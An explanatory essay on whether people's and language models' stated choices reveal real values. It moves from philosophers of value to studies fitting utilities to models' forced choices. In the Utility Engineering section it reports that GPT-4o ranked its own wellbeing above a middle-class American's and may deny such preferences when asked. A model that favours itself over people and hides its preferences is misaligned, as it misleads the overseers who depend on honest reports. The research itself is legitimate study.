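Watson also observes that any nagging desire gives us a reason to end it, and that we can often do this either by satisfying it or by suppressing it, for instance with tranquillisers or a cold shower. Someone who values a thing wants the thing itself. A questioner can turn this into a choice between futures by offering a pill that painlessly removes the desire. The squash player should be glad to take it, but the mother in the forged letters case would surely refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her son, because it would do nothing for him.

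But refusing the pill doesn't prove that the value is independent of the appetite. Watson points out that we value some activities only because we have appetites for them. Someone who loves good food might refuse to lose their hunger permanently, even though they would see little point in dinner if they had never felt hungry.

Watson and Wentworth disagree most sharply about a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Watson contrasts him with a celibate who values sex but gives it up because he thinks a life without it would be more fulfilling. As Watson describes him, the first man sees no reason at all to act on his desires and loses nothing by resisting them. Wentworth would presumably say that this man does value sex and that his upbringing has turned him against it.

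Watson's man gives different answers to "Which future do you judge to be worth bringing about?" and "Which future are you drawn to?" But his judgement depends on his belief that his sexual desires come from the devil. The questioner could ask him to suppose that they have an ordinary biological origin, and see whether his judgement changes. If it does, we might think that he would have valued sex all along had he known the facts.

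### What would a better-informed Ruth choose?

Some philosophers have made this idea into a general theory. Dorsey describes a family of views in which what is good for me depends on what I would desire with full information or full experience, rather than on what I desire now. Lewis's theory also appeals to ideal conditions. In using the method, we could likewise count as Ruth's answer the choice she would make if she were informed and reflective.

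Two examples from *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) show why the proposal is attractive. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that the money could save several people from dying of malaria. If he imagined their lives more vividly, he would give the money away.

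The puppy case is easy to interpret, because Alfred wanted a conscious animal to be happy and didn't have one. Denny's case is harder because he already has the facts, so we have to decide whether his reaction to the vivid picture is more authoritative than his reaction to the piano. It might be, but we could also make the piano more vivid by having someone play it for him. A questioner who describes only one future vividly may change the answer without making it better informed.

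Carlsmith had long regarded something like this theory as his best guess about value. His main objection is that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. Should her ideal self have read it? She may regard it as a kind of brainwashing beforehand, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. The order of people's experiences could matter too. Two versions of Ruth who acquire the same information in different orders could want different futures.

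Making the ideal self much more intelligent makes it harder to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which would like to fill the world with intricate patterns of light reflected by tiny machines. It calls this a bit like happiness, but says that the closest short answer to whether the patterns are conscious is no. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The imagined version tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, and he has no way to tell whether it understands his values better than he does or has lost touch with them. Murphy (1999) reports a similar objection from Connie Rosati. She argues that a person with enough information to assess different possible lives would have changed so much that their desires would have no authority over the person they used to be. Murphy treats this as a difficulty for ideal-self theories,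 not a decisive refutation.

Letting people choose how to idealise themselves may not tell us which method to use. Ruth may have no settled view about this, or may favour a method that she would reject if she knew more about it. If we ask what method her ideal self would choose, we first need to know which ideal self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to settling on the best voting procedure by holding a vote under the best voting procedure. Approval from the person a method produces isn't enough either, because if someone brainwashed Ruth into wanting only paperclips, she might then approve of the brainwashing.

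Carlsmith still sees some use in idealisation. Different methods may largely agree, and even where they don't, they may still rule some things out. He is confident that none of his plausible ideal selves would devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. But he treats these selves as advisers and rejects the idea that one of them has already settled what he values. A friend of his was upset by the thought that the friend's own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith responds that the friend would be free to reject that self's values.

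No questioner can interview a fully informed Ruth. If the real Ruth is asked what she would choose if she knew everything, she will be guessing, probably from what she thinks now. It would be more useful to correct her factual mistakes, describe both futures equally vividly and ask again after she has had a week to think. She could also spend one evening with someone who would save the wilderness and another with someone who would take the money. Doing this with a large group of people, and varying the order of the conversations, would show how far answers like hers depend on that order.

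If they hardly depend on it, the questioner has less reason to worry about which reflective Ruth to consult. If they depend on it heavily, Ruth might have reached the opposite judgement after hearing the same arguments, and more information wouldn't settle which judgement was really hers. She could still decide which to stand by. In Carlsmith's view, a decision like that can create part of what a person values, so the questioner couldn't assume that Ruth held the value before she decided.

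## Is there a settled value for the answer to reveal?

Ruth's two answers raised the probability that she values nature itself from 0.5 to 0.96. This calculation assumes that one of the two descriptions of her was true before she answered, but Bayes' rule would give the same number if neither was. Ruth may never have thought about a wilderness that nobody visits, and may have had no view of it until the questioner asked.

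### A plate of ant larvae

John Wentworth and David Lorell start from the way people talk about their values. One person says they thought they wanted something, then tried it and found it disappointing. Another says they pursued a goal for years before realising that they were following a social script. These people are describing mistaken beliefs about what they valued, not just a change in their urges. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain keeps a picture of its owner's values and corrects it much as it corrects its picture of anything else, using reward signals such as pleasure and disgust as evidence.

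Their example is a diner who eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Next she hears that escamoles are very healthy. This gives her no pleasant sensation, but she already believes that health is valuable, so her opinion of the dish goes up again. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, so her disgust is weak evidence that eating larvae goes against her values. She partly reverses the lower opinion that the disgust caused and tries to override the disgust that remains.

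Statisticians call this last step explaining away. If the pavement is wet, it has probably rained, but rain becomes less likely once we learn that the sprinklers were on. To put invented numbers on the diner's case, suppose she starts with a 0.3 probability that eating larvae goes against her values, and a separate 0.5 probability that she has an automatic aversion to insects. If it goes against her values, she is certain to feel disgust. If it doesn't, the aversion alone produces disgust 80% of the time, and without either cause she feels none. Once she feels disgust, the probability that eating larvae goes against her values rises to

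0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.52.

If she then learns that she does have the aversion, it falls to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.35.

The calculation treats the aversion and her values as separate causes of her disgust. One reader of the essay asked how she could know that the aversion isn't one of her values.

### A creature on a screen

A brain could also be reasoning carefully about values that don't exist. Wentworth imagines a program built to believe that it lives in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells in which patterns form and move. Given input from a webcam, the program would try to locate those patterns, even though there are none in front of the camera.

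In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell try to explain when such reasoning is about something. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of a strange object, a "squirgle", that exists nowhere in the world. A viewer can still discover a scratch on the squirgle, or expect a shiny spot on it to be there a minute later. The idea of a squirgle is useful because one object accounts for many images. They claim that values are fictional in the same sense, and that we see them through reward signals as the viewer sees the squirgle through the screen. On their account, a person's values are real to the extent that we can compactly describe the person's reward signals as products of one consistent valuation. They accept that people's reward signals might not fit such a description, in which case it would be right to deny that people have values.

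Wentworth and Lorell use the same standard to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If the early footage shows one squirgle and the later footage another, the squirgle has changed, but if the viewer notices a feathery patch that was in the early footage too, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Ageing and pregnancy alter a person's reward signals for years, so they count as changing people's values. But suppose someone who thinks he wants power gets the chance to take it by trampling on others, and finds he is too squeamish. If he would have been squeamish at any earlier time, he was wrong about how much he valued power. Wentworth and Lorell think we should treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal, just as a viewer would blame the television if half the screen suddenly turned blue.

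Rats dislike salt until their bodies run short of it, and then they enjoy it. A reader thought it more insightful to say that the rats value keeping their bodies in balance throughout. The reply was that this is correct if a single valuation describes the signals more compactly than two do. The standard needs this comparison of lengths because otherwise any change in values could be rewritten as one constant valuation, and nobody's values would ever change. For example, "She values punk at sixteen and gardening at forty" only joins two valuations in one sentence.

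### Learning, or just changing?

Another reader found the theory as strange as the idea Plato attributes to Socrates, that we learn by recollecting what we have forgotten. He said that trying escamoles would teach him what they are like to eat, but nothing about his values. He compared asking whether he had always liked them to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

He is probably right about the food. The diner wants escamoles for their flavour, which she didn't know until she tasted them, much as the brother wanted penicillin for its effect on his sister. A third reader suggested splitting the question. Before her first bite, the diner doesn't value escamoles in particular, but she may already be someone who would come to like them under most normal circumstances. Tasting them can reveal this fact about her. The same could be true of Ruth and the wilderness, but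 we would have to know how wide a range of circumstances would lead her to choose it. If she would choose the wilderness after one description and the money after another equally fair one, she had both tendencies, and neither is more truly the value she held all along.

The sceptical reader also denied that a teenager who outgrows a grand ideal has discovered anything. He said the teenager's values have changed, as wine changes when it matures in a barrel. People do often say that they used to care about something and no longer do. A questioner can't go back and ask a forty-year-old woman to choose as a sixteen-year-old, but can tell today's sixteen-year-olds some of what she has learned since that age and then ask them to choose. If they choose as she does now, her change of mind may have been mostly a change of belief. If they still choose as she did at sixteen, growing up probably changes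 what people value, although some of what she learned may be impossible to pass on in words.

The hardest objection is about odd signals, and it comes from a reader who imagines loving to sing, then falling ill and finding that singing feels meaningless. We could say that the illness is interfering with the signals, or that this person values singing only when healthy. Both accounts fit every signal, and the reader doesn't see how two people who disagreed about them could settle the disagreement. The reader thinks some disputes about the experience machine are like this.

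Wentworth answers that this uncertainty is ordinary. Physicists can model a gas by treating its temperature as a hidden quantity that determines how widely its particles' speeds vary. Someone who knew the velocity of every particle would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, and no other fact about the gas could make them more certain, but temperature is still a useful idea. Two people with similar reward signals may disagree about their values because their brains started from different priors.

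The comparison with temperature helps less than it seems to. In a gas of a million particles, the remaining uncertainty about the temperature is less than a tenth of a percent, and more particles would reduce it further. More days of illness would not settle the dispute about singing, because the two accounts agree about all of them. In this respect the dispute is closer to the problem of Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite planners, which no amount of observation could solve. While the singer is still ill, the questioner could ask them whether they would like a pill that restored their joy in singing. The reader who raised the case would regard the answer as one more signal. But if the singer wants the pill, the questioner at least knows which account the singer accepts.

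### A mile and an hour

The questioner has only Ruth's answers to go on, and people can answer a question even when there is no fact for the answer to report. *A short dialogue on comparability of values* makes this point. One speaker holds that a person's values can all be compared, because we can ask the person to choose, for instance between a candlelit dinner and a sunset walk on a beach. Anyone who can't choose probably values the two about equally. The other speaker asks whether a mile is heavier than an hour. Nobody can say, so the same reasoning would imply that they weigh about the same, even though neither has a weight.

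The first speaker objects that questions about value feel meaningful, but questions about gods and demons also feel meaningful to many people. The first speaker adds that people show what they value by how they act. The second asks if this means putting a person in a room with two buttons, one for each option, and the first agrees. The second then labels the buttons "one mile is heavier than one hour" and "vice versa".

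Getting an answer doesn't show that there was a settled value to report. This is easy to forget with a forced choice, because any person or language model that complies will give an answer.

One reader pointed out that pressing a button about arithmetic or weight has an effect unrelated to what its label means, whereas a person who presses the button for dinner gets dinner. A choice between futures stipulates that the chosen future will happen, so the chooser has something at stake. This is a good reply to the joke, but it shows only that the choice matters to the person, not that one option was worth more to them before they pressed the button.

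In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang explains more precisely what is wrong with the question about weight. She holds that one thing can be better or worse than another only in some respect, which may combine several values, and that the respect must apply to both things. Tastiness can apply to a lamp, even though lamps aren't tasty, but it can't apply to the number four, so it makes no sense to ask whether four is tastier than beauty. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. By her definition, a mile and an hour are noncomparable in weight, but making an evening go well is a respect that applies to both a dinner and a walk.

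A question of the right kind may still have no answer. Chang calls two things incomparable in some respect if that respect applies to both but neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Philosophers use an example from Joseph Raz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, to show that two options need not be equal when neither is better. A person, here called Lena, could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better to her, so the first speaker in the dialogue would say that she values them equally.

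We can test whether the legal and music careers are equally good by improving one slightly. Suppose the legal career now pays £1,000 a year more, and Lena prefers it to the original legal career. If the original was exactly as good as music, the better-paid one must be better than music. For example, if law and music both have a utility of 50 and the money adds 1, better-paid law has a utility of 51 and she should choose it. But she finds it as hard to choose between better-paid law and music as it was before the raise. So the original careers were not equally good, and since neither was better, no set of utilities can fit all her judgements.

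Because real answers are noisy, the questioner needs many of them. Suppose Lena chooses between two legal careers that differ only in pay, and takes the extra £1,000 in 99 choices out of 100. According to the noisy-choice formula, b times the difference in utility is then about 4.6. If she valued law and music equally at the same pay, and were no more erratic when choosing between them, she would also choose law with an extra £1,000 over music 99 times out of 100. Suppose she chooses it 52 times. To keep a single scale of utility, the questioner would have to assume that b is more than fifty times smaller when she compares law with music than when she compares two legal careers. That is possible, since unlike things are harder to compare, but utilities inferred from such noisy choices are weak evidence of which career she wants.

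Philosophers disagree about what Lena's case shows. Some think one career is better for her, or the two are equally good, but she doesn't know enough to tell. Others think the problem is vague language. Just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, it may be neither true nor false that law is better for her.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She would say that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that such a small difference can't make the next sculptor up incomparable with Mozart, so every sculptor in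 the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with him. This resembles the faulty argument that nobody is bald because losing one hair can't make a man bald.

The questioner can test whether Lena's problem is ignorance. Suppose she can't choose between law and music at any legal salary from £40,000 to £70,000. If she spends a year in each profession and that range shrinks to a few thousand pounds, ignorance was probably the main reason she couldn't choose. If the range stays as wide, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. An answer that would distinguish vagueness from parity is harder to think of, but in either case Lena would have no exact rate of exchange between music and money for the questioner to find.

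Making Lena choose between careers she can't rank can give a false picture of what she values. If she picks freely in such cases, she might take music over law, then a slightly worse legal career over music, and then a slightly worse musical career over that legal career. A questioner who read every choice as a ranking would infer that she prefers the worse musical career to the better one, though she never chose between those two and would deny preferring the worse one.

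Some people object to the comparison itself. Raz imagines someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He doesn't infer that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) connects this with experiments by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, whose participants tended to choose things like friendship over money and found these choices the easiest. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people were following a rule rather than weighing the options. A quick and confident answer may therefore show that someone has a rule without showing how much they value what it protects.

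### Two bets

Lena could not rank the two careers, but even people who rank things readily may reverse their ranking when the question is asked differently. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this in an experiment published in 1971, in which students chose one bet from each of several pairs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safer bet pays $3.95 and the riskier one $3.94. The students also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

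If a student's choices and prices both reflected how much they valued each bet, the two should agree. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that the reversal happens because people arrive at the two answers differently. When people choose, they pay most attention to the chance of winning. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win, because it is also in dollars, and don't lower it enough to account for the chance of losing. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with stricter experiments and real money, but found the same reversals.

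Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct their preferences while answering questions. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) illustrated the idea with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third thinks they are nothing until he calls them.

People are most likely to construct their preferences while answering when they are asked about the bets, because the bets' average payoffs differ by a cent and a small bias is enough to decide between them. But none of the students would have preferred a sure loss of $4 to a sure gain of $4, however the question was put, so even people who construct some preferences while answering already have others.

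### Signs of a value that was already there

The questioner can ask Ruth in several formats to find out which kind of preference she has for the wilderness. She can choose between the two futures, say how much wealth she would give up for the wilderness, or say how small the wilderness would have to be before she took the money. If her answers all rank the futures the same way, she is less likely to have made up her preference to suit the format. If the ranking reverses between formats, as the students' did, at least one of her answers came from the way the question was asked.

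Consistency within one format is weaker evidence. Ten futures make 45 pairs, and a person who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts, so a consistent ranking practically rules out coin tossing. But someone could rank ten abstract nouns by weight just as consistently by always choosing the one that sounded bigger. The questioner therefore has to check whether the answers depend on what happens in the futures or on the words used to describe them. If Ruth's ranking stays the same when the wording changes but shifts when the forest turns out to be a plantation, she is responding to the forest rather than to the wording.

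The questioner can then use some of her answers to predict the rest. If "she values untouched nature" correctly predicts what she says about a coral reef, an uninhabited island and an earthquake, a short description accounts for many answers. Wentworth and Lorell use a similar standard for whether values are real, but apply it to reward signals instead of answers.

Answers that stay the same over time can mislead, because the first answer may cause the later ones. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. Lena might choose music tonight for no decisive reason and be a devoted musician within a year. If she were asked again then, her answer would reveal a real value, but one she acquired by answering the first time. To detect this in a large population, the questioner could ask half the people now and everyone in six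 months. If people who answered before have more settled preferences than those answering for the first time, the earlier question probably helped to form them. With one person, the best check is what she did before anybody asked, such as which causes she gave to or which places she made an effort to protect.

Ruth may turn out to have had a preference for the wilderness but no fixed sum she would give up for it. Suppose she had already campaigned for forests for years and chooses the wilderness over slightly more wealth in every question format, but says she would give up £50 a year for it in one survey and £5,000 in another. The questioner then has good reason to think she cared about the wilderness before the first question, but should not average the two sums to find out how much.

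## What happens when language models are asked?

Ruth gets tired of questions, remembers what she said last time and wants to look consistent. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it, has no memory of its earlier answers if each question starts a new conversation. A questioner can also ask it far more questions than any person would sit through. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between described states of the world and fitted utilities to the answers. They concluded that the more capable models had coherent values.

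### Five hundred futures

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 one-line outcomes. Some concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Others concern "you", such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending an hour writing an essay on Hume. The researchers showed the model two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". This was a forced choice, so the model couldn't say that it had no preference.

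Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers used 8,965 of them, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had not come up often. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of about 180,000 answers per model.

A one-line description leaves much of the future unspecified. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that already believes cancer has been cured might give "cancer has been cured" a low utility, because nothing would change for that model. It is also unclear what future a language model is choosing when it chooses to receive a kayak.

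### From answers to utilities

To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstonian model, which differs from the noisy-choice formula in giving every outcome its own amount of noise. The utility of an outcome is a normal variable, meaning that it varies along a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is as if the respondent drew a slightly different utility for each outcome every time and picked the outcome with the higher draw. The chance of choosing x over y is then

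P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The top of the fraction is the difference in means, and the bottom is the combined spread.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the discovery of a new species in the Amazon has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the chance of choosing the new species is Φ(0.6), or 0.73. In 20 answers, we would expect the model to choose it 14 or 15 times. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the chance would be Φ(0.3), or 0.62, and we would expect the model to choose it about 12 times.

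A computer then searches for the 500 means and 500 standard deviations that best reproduce a model's answers. The researchers check these values by using them to predict which outcome the model will usually choose in pairs that were not used in the fitting.

### When the answer is always "A"

Some answers depended on the order of the options. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick option B when it had no clear preference.

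Mazeika and colleagues show each pair of outcomes in both orders and average the results, so a model that always picks A counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They argue that always picking one letter indicates indifference when the model has no other way to show it. In support, they show that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict better across a wide range of models.

Averaging clearly removes a distortion, but this doesn't show that the models were indifferent. If GPT-4o valued the car at exactly $3,000, it should have chosen $3,001 over the car. If the order of the options decided its answer at every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, it would be more like Lena, who couldn't choose between law and music over a wide range of salaries. We can't tell which is true from the three sums in the example.

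### More capable models, tidier answers

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers correctly predicted its choice in 92.0% of the new pairs, while utilities fitted to coin tosses did so in 50.3%. Accuracy generally rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. More capable models were also less likely to make cyclical choices, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues write that the chance of such a cycle falls below 1% in the largest models, although their figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%.

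The researchers found similar trends in other tests. As models became more capable, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A simple statistical predictor could also estimate the utilities from a large model's internal activity almost as well as from its answers, but it did little better than chance with a small model.

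These results show that GPT-4o wasn't answering at random. They also show that one set of utilities can predict many of its answers, which was the test for whether Ruth had a stable preference for untouched nature. But the 92% is partly due to easy questions. The researchers drew the test pairs at random, so many must have been like the choice between an asteroid and a coffee mug.

A model's ranking can also be consistent without showing what the model wants, since a model could be just as consistent about whether a mile is heavier than an hour. We could assume that Ruth, like other people, usually chooses what she values, but a language model's answers may instead reflect what it learned about which answers people tend to write and approve of. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect that overlapping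 training text is the cause. They still call the result a value system because the answers have far more structure than a collection of separate biases. Whether that name is right depends largely on what the utilities can predict besides answers to similar questions.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country X,

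U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each country. By finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have the same utility, they calculated an exchange rate. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

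For example, suppose that a is 1 for both countries, and that b is 0 for Japan and −2.3 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 0, because ln 1 is 0. American lives reach a utility of 0 when ln N is 2.3, which is about ten lives. If utility rises more slowly with the number of lives, so that a is only 0.5 for both countries, American lives don't reach 0 until ln N is 4.6, and the exchange rate becomes about a hundred to one.

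The gap between the countries at a single life is 2.3 in both cases, so the extra factor of ten comes entirely from the model's weaker response to the number of lives. People who offered almost the same sum for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 would also produce extreme exchange rates if someone fitted this curve to their answers. A rate of ten to one may therefore reflect both a bias between nationalities and insensitivity to scale.

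### Does Bob's hard work count as a means?

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 two-step Markov processes, in which each of two starting states leads to one of two end states with fixed probabilities. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

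If hard work matters only for where it leads, its utility should be the average of the utilities of the two end states, weighted by their probabilities. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and not working hard 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The researchers looked for the end-state values that best fit each model's utilities under this rule, and measured the remaining error.

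The error tended to be smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.56 between error and MMLU score. When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the error was much larger and no longer fell as capability rose. They conclude that the models value some outcomes as means to an end.

The pattern fits that conclusion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model gives high utilities to anything admirable. Such a model would rank hard work and promotion above their alternatives without connecting the two, so it would do well with the realistic probabilities and badly with the reversed ones. The penicillin case suggests a better test, which is to offer the end without the means. If Bob is certain to get his promotion either way, a model that valued his hard work only as a means should assign the same utility whether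 or not he works hard.

### Letting the model decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the differences between countries came partly from the forced choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it rated some countries' lives above others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score.

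This is strong evidence that the format affected the result. But Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates. The neutral answer is also the one a developer would train a model to give, and Mazeika and colleagues had already said that GPT-4o might deny its preferences. GPT-4o may have counted all lives equally and broken ties consistently when it had to choose, or it may have had a ranking and avoided stating it.

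Asking about unequal numbers of lives could distinguish these explanations. Suppose GPT-4o could save three Americans or one Japanese person, or say that it has no preference. If it counts lives equally, it should save the three Americans. If it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should save the Japanese person. If it says it has no preference even here, it is probably avoiding the question.

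Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models of the time on 180 survey questions about public issues. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another test, models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first significantly changed the ratings for three of the six cultural dimensions.

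### Improving an option can make it lose

A person who prefers A to B should usually also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test newer models. They took outcomes from the original list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave a ladder of seven rungs. An invented example runs from citizens who can criticise their government only at home to citizens who can do so anywhere without fear. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

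A model passes on a given ladder and rival if moving up a rung never makes it choose the ladder's outcome less often. Win rates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75 on successive rungs would pass, but 0.35, 0.50 and 0.48 would fail. Some models took the test both with and without "reasoning", which means working through a problem before answering.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
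| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. They therefore recognised the improvement, yet improving an outcome often made them less likely to choose it over a rival. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are.

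The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. In most cases a steadily rising curve still fitted the win rates well. A person with consistent values whose choices were somewhat random would also fail sometimes. If two neighbouring rungs each had a true win rate of one half and were each tried 20 times independently, the higher one would win fewer times than the lower one about 44% of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, and their choices were usually close to unanimous, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

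GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. But this is one family of models, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the result is weak evidence about size in general. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less coherent. The high score of Claude Opus 4.6 should be treated with some caution, because that model wrote the ladders.

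Models failed most often on religion and personal freedom, where they passed only about 40% of the time on average. For outcomes about life and species, they passed 68% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, a model may have a fairly settled ranking on subjects where people mostly agree, but no single ranking where they don't.

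### The same choice in a news article

To check whether their results depended on wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions after long records of programming work. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the choices inside a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The study tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the rankings within some categories changed considerably. The median change in the exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life into about 25 to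 one or four to one.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hardly any task would make a model prefer an asteroid strike to a kayak, and large differences in utility like this one keep the overall utilities similar. Exchange rates depend on small differences, which the logarithm turns into large ratios. The broad ranking of outcomes is therefore much more reliable than any particular exchange rate.

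Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people and which is more democratic. All five models leaned more towards richer countries when asked without a task, and more towards poorer ones when writing a video blog. Asking without a task therefore has its own effect on the answers, and the researchers found that those answers were not an average of the ones from the other settings.

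A model writing a video blog may be choosing what a video blogger would say, just as a novelist can make a character choose something she would never choose herself. But we know which choices are the novelist's own because she has a life outside her novels. Anyone who discounts the model's choices in the blog for this reason has to explain why its answer when asked directly is its own, and not what it expects a helpful assistant to say.

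### Will a model work for what it prefers?

The best check on Ruth's answers was what she had done before anyone asked. The nearest equivalent for a model is how it behaves during other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94%, so these models also answered consistently.

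They then asked each model to write essays, summarize grant proposals, report on technical failures and translate from Chinese as part of a competition. They promised the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt, and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which work was better without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts to find out whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the work.

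| First prompt, compared with second prompt | Judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51% |
| A strong appeal to do well, compared with no appeal | 77% |
| Calling the model "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful cause, compared with no cause | 41% |

Promising models an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference to the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. They were able to do better, because a direct appeal improved their work in 25 of the 28. They also took some account of what their success would pay for, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful, perhaps because developers train models not to help with harm.

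A model could still have preferences that don't affect its work, just as a translator who loves forests may translate carefully even for a logging company. But if she could do better and believed that a forest depended on it, we would expect her to try. Zhou and Ackerman report that offering models a preferred outcome did no better than offering nothing, though the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Many of the prizes also saved lives whether the model ranked them high or low, so the difference between them may have been too small to matter.

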